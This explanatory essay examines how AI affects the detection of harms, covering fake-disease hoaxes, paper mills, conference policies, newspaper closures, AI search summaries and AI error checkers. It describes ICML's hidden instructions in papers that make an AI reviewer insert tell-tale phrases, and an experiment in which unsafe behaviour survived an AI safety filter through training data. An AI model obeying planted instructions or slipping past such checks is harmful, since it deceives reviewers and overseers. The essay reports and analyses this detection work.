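In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens. She wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team posted two blog posts and two preprints about it. Preprints are papers that no reviewer has checked.

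The preprints describing bixonimania, an invented disease, contained clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated that it was made up. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots suggested ordinary causes first and reached bixonimania after ruling those out.

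Three researchers in India then cited the invented work in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The journal retracted their paper in March 2026 because three of its references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease, according to *Retraction*, its notice on Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026). The researchers disagree with the decision.

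Osmanovic Thunström believes the *Cureus* paper made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. Someone who checked a chatbot's answer against a journal would then have found two sources that agreed, although both relied on the same hoax. Nobody has established whether the three researchers found the preprint through a chatbot or an ordinary search, and one case can't show how often this happens. The hoax was easier to expose than most errors would be, because Osmanovic Thunström had filled the preprints with clues and could confirm that she had invented the disease.

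### Formulaic papers from public health data

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 5,000 Americans a year, and anyone can download the results. A researcher can pick one disease and one possible cause, test whether they go together, and write up the answer using a template. The survey has hundreds of variables, so many pairs will appear related by chance alone. If someone tests 1,000 unrelated pairs at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significant.

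In a 2025 *PLOS Biology* study, Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues counted an average of about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. They looked closely at 28 papers linking single factors to depression, and only 13 of the links remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

These papers can make a real harm hard to spot among false ones. A true report that some chemical causes depression looks much like the other 27, and an expert needs hours to tell them apart.

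AI is only part of the explanation. The count had already jumped in 2022, and most of that year's papers must have been under way before ChatGPT appeared in November. From 2021 on, more than 90% of first authors worked at institutions in China, where hospitals and universities have often rewarded doctors for publishing. AI makes the template quicker to fill in and probably made the later rise steeper. But Suchak and colleagues could not show that AI had written any particular paper.

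Paper mills are also older than chatbots. Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues estimated in 2025 that suspected paper-mill articles had been doubling every year and a half, while all scientific articles doubled about every 15 years. In 2023 the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 articles from its Hindawi journals, most of which were submitted before ChatGPT was released. AI has made this fraud cheaper, but it was already growing fast.

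### What journals and conferences have tried

Most journals responded by asking authors to disclose their use of AI. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5.2 million papers and 5,114 leading journals, about 70% of which had such a policy. AI-assisted writing grew as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 that they could read in full, 76 disclosed AI help with writing. They estimated that by early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

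He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too recent to show an effect. Most of the policies also allow AI for editing as long as its use is disclosed. Even judged by disclosure, they have done poorly, although the share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

Checking references works better, but it requires human review. ICLR used software to compare references with several databases. Because the software raised many false alarms, at least three people reviewed each suspicious paper before the conference could reject it. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

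Badalova and Mayr's test of five such programs shows why people still had to check references themselves. The test used 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive program, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. If it performed the same way on 10,000 references of which 0.27% were invented, it would catch 26 of the 27 and flag about 5,000 real ones. These error rates are rough because the test used only three documents. But even a program with a tenth of RefChecker's false-alarm rate would flag about 20 real references for each invented one it caught.

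Conferences have handled AI-written text less consistently:

- For reviews, ICLR ran two detectors and told the senior reviewers, called area chairs, which reviews both had classified as entirely AI-generated. It left them to judge the quality. This was cautious, and ICLR has not reported how many of these reviews the chairs discounted.
- NeurIPS rejected 178 of the papers submitted to its 2026 track for opinion papers, or 18.4%, as AI-written, and asked the authors of another 123 to prove that people had done substantial work on them.
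- A different NeurIPS track forbids reviewers to use AI at all, while the main conference is testing approved AI support for them.
- ICML, a third large conference, put hidden instructions in the papers it sent out, so that an AI asked to write a review would insert particular phrases. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes the consequences for anyone it caught breaking the rules they had agreed to, which included rejection of their own papers. ICML rejected nearly 500 papers this way.

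ICML's method had the strongest effect because it produced direct evidence and penalized the reviewer. But it catches only people who paste in a whole paper and don't read the output, and reviewers who know about the method can avoid it. According to *Nature*, arXiv has decided to ban researchers who submit invented references, and the publishers PLOS and Frontiers have tightened their rules for papers based on open health data. It is too early to tell whether these measures will reduce the number of bad papers or lead researchers to submit them elsewhere.

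### What happens when a newspaper closes

Outside science, most harms become public through reporters. American newspapers closed in different places at different times, so researchers can measure what a place loses when its paper closes.

Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter (2022) compared local facilities of publicly listed companies in places that lost a newspaper with facilities elsewhere, before and after the closure. After a closure, recorded violations of federal rules rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15%. Since the number of violations rose so little, the larger penalties suggest that the violations became more serious. The researchers checked that local economic conditions did not account for the result.

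These figures come from cases that federal agencies found. The effect of newspaper closures could be measured only because those agencies were still detecting violations. If agencies rely on newspapers for leads, they would have found a smaller share of the violations after a closure, and the true increase would be larger than 1.1%.

Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy (2020) found that lenders charged local governments more after a newspaper closed. Borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about $650,000 for an average bond issue. Government wages and deficits also tended to rise. A town's decline could explain both the closure and the higher borrowing costs, so the researchers compared counties with similar neighbours. They also used the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers but had little reason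 to affect a town's credit.

Pamela Campa matched newspaper coverage with the toxic emissions that American plants have to report. She found in 2018 that plants cut their emissions by about 29% after newspapers reported on them, relative to plants with no coverage. Newspapers tend to write about the worst polluters, which also have the most room to improve, so the coverage may not have caused all of that difference. To address this, Campa also compared plants with more and fewer newspapers nearby. *Green Dies in Darkness?*, a later study by Jiang and Kong, found that pollution rose after newspapers closed.

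All these effects are modest, and a few basis points will not ruin a town. But residents would not easily notice the harms, because they do not see their council's interest rate or what a plant would have emitted if a reporter had been watching. Sen's argument about famine likewise depends on reporters being present, since the press can warn only of what they observe.

### AI search summaries and visits to publishers

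Since May 2024 Google has shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. A reader who gets an answer there has less reason to visit the newspaper that reported it, and publishers earn advertising and subscription money from those visits.

Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of searches that showed one. Google disputes this kind of comparison because summaries appear more often for certain questions, including some that people would have settled without clicking anyway. In August 2025 it claimed that the total clicks it sends to websites had stayed roughly stable over the year.

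Publishers' own records contradict this. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reported in January 2026 that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites using the analytics company Chartbeat fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. The American presidential election took place in November 2024, so the decline would have looked smaller if measured from a quieter month.

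Wikipedia allows a better comparison. Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan compared English articles, whose readers could see Google's AI Overviews, with the same articles in four languages for which Google had not yet introduced them. They estimated that the summaries reduced visits to the English articles by about 15%. The effect on news may differ, because a summary answers a question about a capital city more completely than a question about yesterday's court hearing.

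Chatbots have replaced only a small share of the visits that news sites have lost from search. The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT sent news sites about 25 million visits in the first five months of 2025. By then, monthly visits from search had fallen by about 600 million from their 2024 peak.

The effect on a newsroom depends on how much of its traffic comes from search. If a publisher gets a third of its visits from Google and loses a third of those, its total visits fall by 11%. That is a serious loss for a business with thin margins, but far smaller than headlines about a collapse in search traffic suggest.

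### How accurately chatbots report the news

The largest test of chatbots as a source of news was a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31%, with missing or misleading attributions for example, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including out-of-date information.

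The journalists were judging products that compete with their employers, and they counted a misattributed quotation as a significant problem even when the facts were right. The systems have also improved. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% within months. The models in the study are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

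But even an entirely accurate chatbot depends on other people's reporting. It can tell a resident what the local paper found out about the water supply, and once the paper closes, it may have nothing to pass on. This test asked chatbots only about published stories, so it could not detect missing coverage.

### How much of journalism's decline is due to AI

American newspapers were shrinking long before ChatGPT arrived, as they lost advertising to Craigslist, Google and Facebook. Newspaper newsroom employment fell by 57% between 2008 and 2020, from about 71,000 people to 31,000, according to Pew. By the middle of 2022, researchers at Northwestern University counted about 2,500 newspapers that had disappeared since 2005, or roughly 150 a year. In the year to autumn 2025 they counted 136. Closures have continued at about the same pace since ChatGPT arrived, so AI cannot have caused most of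 them.

Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman reached a similar conclusion about larger publishers in a December 2025 working paper. They found a moderate decline in visits to news sites that began only after August 2024, and no evidence that publishers had yet replaced editorial staff with AI. But a fall in revenue usually takes time to affect newsroom jobs, so cuts may still come.

Publishers have had little success in protecting themselves. Some have sued AI companies, and others have sold them licences to use their articles, which mostly benefits the biggest publishers. Many ask AI companies not to crawl their sites. Zhao and Berman found that large publishers who did so lost 23% of their total visits, and 14% of visits by people, relative to publishers who did not. Google's summaries are even harder to avoid, because the settings that keep an article out of them also remove the description under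 its link in ordinary search results. In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed making Google give publishers a separate choice.

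## Can AI itself make harms easier to detect?

AI can already find errors that peer reviewers missed, cheaply enough to check papers that nobody would otherwise reread. It can also search large records and present evidence to people who hold false beliefs. It is least dependable at checking AI, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

Software has an advantage over human observers in detecting harms unrelated to AI, because lead, hunger and lack of sleep impair people but not programs. A program that searches hospital records for signs of a new poison will work as well in a badly poisoned town as in a healthy one, as long as people still enter the records.

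### Finding errors in papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5. One copy of the model lists objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and a second copy removes the doubtful ones. They ran it on 2,500 papers published by NeurIPS, ICLR and a machine-learning journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers.

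The researchers then examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed that 263 of them, or 83%, were mistakes. They thought about a third of the confirmed mistakes might affect a paper's results or mislead its readers. When they inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, the checker found 60% of them. But the people confirming the flags had built the checker, and they chose the 60 papers from those in which it had flagged something potentially serious, so the 83% may not hold for papers in general.

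The checker also provided a baseline by checking old and new papers in the same way, which would take human reviewers far too long. The average number of mistakes it found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and the number still rose when Bianchi and colleagues counted only mistakes in the first ten pages. AI-assisted writing may be partly responsible, and so may hurried authors in a fast-growing field, but the count doesn't show how much either contributed.

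In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, some of them the same model with different settings. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The best cost about 30 cents a paper, so a conference could check 20,000 submissions for about $6,000. Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in a paper and sent it to human reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, who found fewer than three on average. The two tests used different papers and errors, so their scores are only loosely comparable.

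All eleven systems missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had made by deleting something from a paper. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant, and no system commented on its absence. This weakness matters because people often hide harms by omission, as when a company leaves a trial out of its report. Litvak also did not measure false alarms, and somebody would have to read the 512 comments that the best system made on the ten papers.

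AI agents can also repeat the work behind a paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. In another test, an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A further check of the disagreements found errors by both the agent and the human audit.

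Fraud is harder to confirm than a wrong formula. Baptiste Scancar, Adrian Barnett and colleagues trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of papers that journals had retracted as products of paper mills. They reported in the *BMJ* in 2026 that the model flagged nearly 10% of 2.6 million cancer papers. A flag means only that a paper's wording resembles that of the retracted papers, so an editor would still have to look for evidence of fraud.

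AI can also help find faults in other AI systems. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on other models. In one experiment, the system trained a model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, collected its answers, and kept only those that another AI, checking each one separately, judged safe. It then trained a second model on these safe answers. The second model gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 20.3% before training and 18.3% for a model trained on safe answers from a normal model. The harm appeared only when the agents tested the finished model. Researchers had already shown a similar effect with other kinds of training data. People still set the system's research goals.

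### Searching records and checking claims

Reporters often have more records than they can read. In 2023 *The New York Times* searched satellite pictures of southern Gaza for craters left by 2,000-pound bombs, using an image-recognition program that marked more than 1,600 possible craters. Reporters checked each one, discarded shadows, water towers and older craters, and measured the rest, which left 208. In 2024 the newspaper used language models to find revealing passages in about five million words of transcripts from an American group that promoted claims of election fraud. In both cases the program only had to narrow the search, because reporters could check the craters and passages themselves.

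A verdict on whether a claim is true is harder to confirm at a glance. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied posts that users of the social network X asked two AI accounts, Grok and Perplexity, to check in 2025. On 100 posts that professional fact-checkers also rated, Grok agreed with the professionals about 55% of the time and Perplexity about 58%. This was slightly less often than the professionals agreed with one another, which was 64% of the time.

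Accurate AI fact-checks do not always help readers. In a 2024 experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts became no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people believed it less.

### Changing false beliefs through dialogue

People also have to believe a sound finding, and AI may help with that too. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months.

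*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the work with 2,193 Americans to find out why it succeeds. Each participant described a conspiracy theory and rated its truth from 0 to 100. Most then talked to an AI that argued against the theory, and everyone rated it again. The researchers varied the conversation in two experiments.

| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
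|---|---|---|
| First | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Second | Dialogue about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

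In the first experiment, only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard dialogue. It could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so smaller ones may exist. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the dialogue also worked on people who had little trust in AI. The result is encouraging because it suggests that evidence still persuades people when it answers their own reasons for believing something.

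The effect has limits. After the standard dialogue in the second experiment, the average participant still rated the theory at about 66, and 23% of those who had thought it more likely true than false now thought it more likely false. Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the dialogue this time, among people who had agreed to take a paid survey.

AI can also spread false beliefs. In another 2026 paper, Costello and other researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Its arguments for the theory raised belief about as much as its arguments against it lowered belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

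These dialogues work because the model can draw on evidence that people have already collected. If nobody has documented a harm, the model can offer little help and might even discourage a correct suspicion. A chatbot trained on the medical literature of 1960 would probably have told someone worried about lead in her blood, fluently and with references, that lead was a normal constituent of the body. In the 2024 study, the AI did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, but those had already been documented.

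### A harm that everyone is discussing

Researchers widely discuss AI's effects on thinking and information. Yang and colleagues, for example, gather evidence on each of the mechanisms that worry them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of Americans said that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% said it would make them better. That so many people suspect a harm is strong evidence against any claim that AI has already disabled society's ability to notice its effects.

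However, people can suspect a harm for decades without knowing its size or cause. A national conference discussed leaded gasoline in 1925, but Patterson did not estimate how much lead a human body should contain until forty years later. More recently, programmers and outside experts had heard a great deal about AI programming tools and expected them to save time, but in METR's first trial the work took longer with them.

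But suspicion prompts people to measure things. Many of the experiments on AI and thinking exist because researchers were worried, and some of them measured a loss within weeks. Governments can also act before anyone has settled the size of a harm, as when they began planning to phase out CFCs before the ozone hole was discovered. The distinction between noticing a harm and proving it therefore matters most for effects that take years to appear or that outsiders cannot measure. For example, outsiders struggle to measure how far AI is automating AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

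### Earlier alarms

People have often worried too much about new media. The psychologist Amy Orben (2020) compares recent fears about screens with a 1941 study that described more than half of the children it surveyed as addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

Elections are the best recent test. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. A few months earlier, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued that such fears were overblown, because false content was already plentiful and few people sought it out, so using AI to make more of it would change little. In 2025 Simon and Altay reviewed the previous year's elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that the worst predictions had not come true.

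The available counts support them. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around major elections in 2024. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral pieces of AI content across the British, French and European elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and judged that half were not meant to deceive.

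In *Nature* in 2024, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues disputed the wider argument, saying that misinformation can damage a democracy even if most people see little of it. They cited the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Simon and Altay's case mostly concerned posts, images and videos, and newer evidence on chatbots weakens part of it. In experiments published in late 2025, conversations with a chatbot that argued for a candidate moved opposing voters by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in Canada and Poland, and by up to about 4 in the United States. These figures do not show that AI has swung an election, because persuading paid volunteers who have agreed to talk is much easier than reaching voters during a campaign.

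The failed forecasts are a good reason to be less confident in other alarms about AI. But they were about whether false content would change votes, and counts of deepfakes don't measure whether people check their work less or whether researchers are losing comparison groups. The counts are also incomplete, since Meta's share leaves out any AI content that its fact-checkers did not review or recognize. Still, researchers in 2024 were able to look for the predicted harm and report publicly that they had not found much of it.

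### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports, 50 of which contain an error, and a second AI checks them and normally misses one error in ten. If its misses are unrelated to how the errors arose, about 5 faulty reports will get through. If it shares the misconceptions behind half of the errors and so misses all of those, about 28 will.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes,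 but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. A wrong option can tempt any reader, and a separate review estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in this widely used test are faulty. Two good models that give the same "wrong" answer may therefore sometimes both be right, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are.

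Other tests also found that AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote could not identify which one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to about two independent votes after researchers adjusted for shared errors.

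Readers are likely to count all nine. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe "correlation neglect", the tendency to treat related sources as separate and so become too confident.

Shared errors do less damage when people use AI systems to search for problems than when they accept the answer most systems give. Together, the eleven systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Only one system needs to find an error if a person can confirm it, although the systems made 3,641 comments in all for people to check. The systems also tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance that all eleven would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and they would almost certainly have caught every one. Some errors are hard for any reader to find, so shared training may not be the only reason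 that all eleven missed seven of them.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does, using a scale developed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that at the second-highest level, "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at the highest level, full autonomy. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

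According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic produced the figures by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages and documents, and grouping them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

The second model is a weak check on the first. If both overestimate Claude's contribution in the same way, they will agree and the index will be too high. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. It also tends to underrate more accurate models. Their evidence comes from exam questions, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's index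 is too high or too low. Bias also explains the rise since February less easily than it explains the level of the index, provided that the company rated both months in the same way.

Asking employees might not work better. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and its own earlier finding that people answer such questions inaccurately.

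*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that leave less to a rater's judgment, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. An accountant could check that from the company's books. An outside auditor with access to the records could also test the present index by rating 300 randomly chosen tasks, enough to estimate, to within about 5 percentage points, the share of tasks that Claude leads.

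### When an AI checker is independent

Whether an AI checker is an independent detector depends on what it is checking. A model that looks for poisoning in hospital records is independent of the poison, but it is not independent when it checks whether AI has made doctors' notes less accurate, because it may have learned from similar notes or helped to write them. Buying the checker from another company reduces this dependence, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some remains. Engineers would call the remaining danger a common-cause failure.

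An AI that checks other AI should therefore be tested on problems whose answers do not come from AI, such as errors that people planted and confirmed. It should also be possible to confirm its findings without trusting a model. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) gives an example from papers written by nine AI research agents. Most of the unsupported numbers in these papers were real values that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment or measurement. A program that checked only whether a number appeared somewhere in the agents' files accepted almost all of them. A stricter program used fixed rules to trace each number to the result it was supposed to describe, and it was usually right when it certified one. It also failed to certify many sound numbers, so a failure did not mean that a number was false. When AI judged the papers instead, changing the judge doubled the number that passed.

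For AI to make harms easier to detect, its spread must not weaken the AI checkers. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found a dataset size in one paper that was 100 times too large. It had no search tool, so it must have learned the true size in training. A later model trained on papers that repeat the wrong figure might miss the error.

People also need to be able to judge what the checker finds. The *Times* reporters could tell a crater from a water tower, and Bianchi and colleagues could tell a faulty proof from a sound one. If people lose these skills because AI does the work for them, a checker may keep raising correct alarms that nobody can confirm.

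## How could a society keep means of detection that AI does not affect?

A society could keep records from before chatbots, regularly test people working without AI, and pay for research and inspection that AI companies do not control. Most of these measures already exist in some form, but few were designed to detect the effects of AI. They would not have to replace all other means of detection. In the detection model, making a quarter of existing capacity independent more than tripled the chance of finding a severe self-concealing harm.

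### Archives from before 2022

Builders of very sensitive radiation detectors have often looked for steel made before the first nuclear explosion in 1945. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air, which for decades after the war left traces of fallout in the metal. The programmer John Graham-Cumming named a website after this "low-background steel", and the site lists collections of text that people wrote before chatbots.

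Such archives protect the baseline, the third step in the chain of detection. Libraries hold most of what publishers printed, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that runs on tens of millions of dollars a year, has saved copies of web pages since 1996. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stored a February 2020 snapshot of its public projects on film in a disused Arctic mine.

Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 had disappeared. AI has made archiving them harder. In August 2025 the discussion site Reddit stopped the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been collecting Reddit's posts through the archive.

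An archive also holds only what somebody thought worth saving. It can show how people wrote in 2021, but not how often an office clerk caught a wrong total or how long readers spent checking a claim, and nobody can collect that information now. Measuring these habits in 2026 would give a worse baseline than measuring them in 2021 would have, since many people already use AI, but probably a better one than waiting until 2030.

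### Regular tests without AI

Tests that people take without AI show whether the observers in the second step can still do their work, and repeating the tests provides a baseline. The largest is PISA, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Every few years, it tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science under supervision. Taking part costs a country between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars.

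About 690,000 students took the 2022 PISA test. The average mathematics score in OECD countries had fallen by about 15 points since 2018, a record drop, and the average reading score by about 10. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so AI did not cause these declines. School closures during the pandemic explain part of them, but scores in many countries had been falling for years before the pandemic.

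The 2025 round of PISA was the first since ChatGPT's release. A change in scores since 2022 could come from chatbots, phones, lessons missed during the pandemic, or whatever caused the earlier decline. Even a rise in scores could hide a loss due to AI. Students in nearly every country can open a chatbot, so PISA has no unexposed country for comparison.

The OECD also tests adults. In 2022 and 2023 its interviewers visited about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Compared with about a decade earlier, literacy had clearly risen only in Denmark and Finland. Few adults used chatbots regularly then, so the survey is probably the best record of unassisted adult skills just before AI use became widespread. But it runs only about once a decade, and by the next round AI's effects will be mixed with those of ten years of other changes.

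Governments could shorten the wait by testing a smaller sample every year and asking people how they use AI. By a rough calculation, 4,000 adults a year would be enough to detect a change of 4 or 5 points on the survey's 500-point scale. (The American average for literacy fell by 12 points between 2017 and 2023.)

Professional exams are held more often, but examiners keep changing them. Among nurses educated in the United States, the share who passed the national licensing exam on the first attempt rose from about 80% in 2022 to about 91% in 2024, while chatbots were spreading. But the exam changed format in April 2023, and nursing students were recovering from pandemic teaching, so we can infer little about AI's effect from the rise.

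Licensing exams test people entering a profession, but the Polish colonoscopy study raised a worry about experienced doctors, so aviation is a better model. Airline pilots must show in a simulator at least once a year that they can handle emergencies. In 2013 the US aviation regulator reported an increase in manual flying errors and urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Marchal and colleagues propose something similar for knowledge in general, "knowledge sanctuaries" that would protect people's resilience.

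All these tests measure reading, calculation or professional knowledge. None directly measures whether people notice that something is wrong, which would take planted errors.

### Interviewers and paid comparison groups

Interviewing a random sample in person protects a survey from programs that fill in answers, because the interviewer can see that a person is responding. The General Social Survey has done this in the United States since 1972, though it now also collects answers online. The European Social Survey began with face-to-face interviews in 2002 but plans to move to web and paper questionnaires by 2027.

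Cost is one reason. At illustrative prices of $500 per interview and $3 per online response, a survey of 2,000 people costs $1 million instead of $6,000. Random samples also fail when people refuse to take part. By 2023, for reasons unrelated to AI, only about 17% of the households selected for Britain's Labour Force Survey were responding, and the statistics office suspended the survey's results.

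It would be cheaper to interview a few hundred people in person alongside a large online survey and compare the answers, as Zhang and colleagues did. A growing gap between the two sets of answers would suggest that the online ones were becoming less reliable.

Interviews cannot create a group of people who work without AI, so researchers may have to pay people to do so. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users about $100 each to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Those who left became a little happier and knew less about the news. The researchers could check that people stayed off the site, because a deactivated account disappears. A promise not to use AI is much harder to check, since AI is now part of search engines, phones and office software.

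METR is considering higher pay and other design changes for its trials of programmers, but those trials measure effects over weeks or months. Measuring slow losses of skill would require paying people to work without AI for years. Giving 500 office workers $10,000 a year for three years would cost $15 million. The volunteers would probably differ from other workers, and some would drop out as colleagues with AI overtook them.

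### Who pays for the research and holds the data

AI companies do much of the research on how AI affects people, partly because they have access to the users. In March 2026 OpenAI released a framework for measuring how ChatGPT affects learning over time. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted that no long-term study had yet shown generative AI's effects on learning. According to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*, OpenAI ran a randomized trial with more than 300 college students, in which those who used ChatGPT's study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those without AI. The difference in neuroscience was inconclusive.

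Anthropic followed 2,000 of its users for six months. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, quotes its finding that their sense of their own capabilities declined slightly, particularly among young adults. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but the study had no comparison group and relied on self-ratings. People using AI tend to overestimate their work, so a lower rating might even mean that they were judging themselves more accurately.

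Companies can shape research without hiding any results. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that industry built nearly all of the largest models. In medicine, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies paid for by a product's manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. Nobody has a near-monopoly on AI research like the one Kehoe had on lead research, but AI companies control access to their models and users.

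Outside checks on safety research also seem rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is tiny, and one person classified all the papers, but even the upper end of the estimated share of papers citing such a check is only 28%.

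Government and AI companies could share the cost of research, as government and vehicle makers do for air pollution. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have jointly paid for the Health Effects Institute, which chooses and supervises its own research. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry had disputed the studies, but the reanalysis confirmed their main results. A similar institute for AI would protect the fourth step, inference about cause. It could still fail if the government withdrew its half of the money or companies refused to share data.

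Outsiders now see mostly the data AI companies choose to release. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published equally detailed figures. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI writes that the law should require AI companies to track and report how much AI is speeding up their own research.

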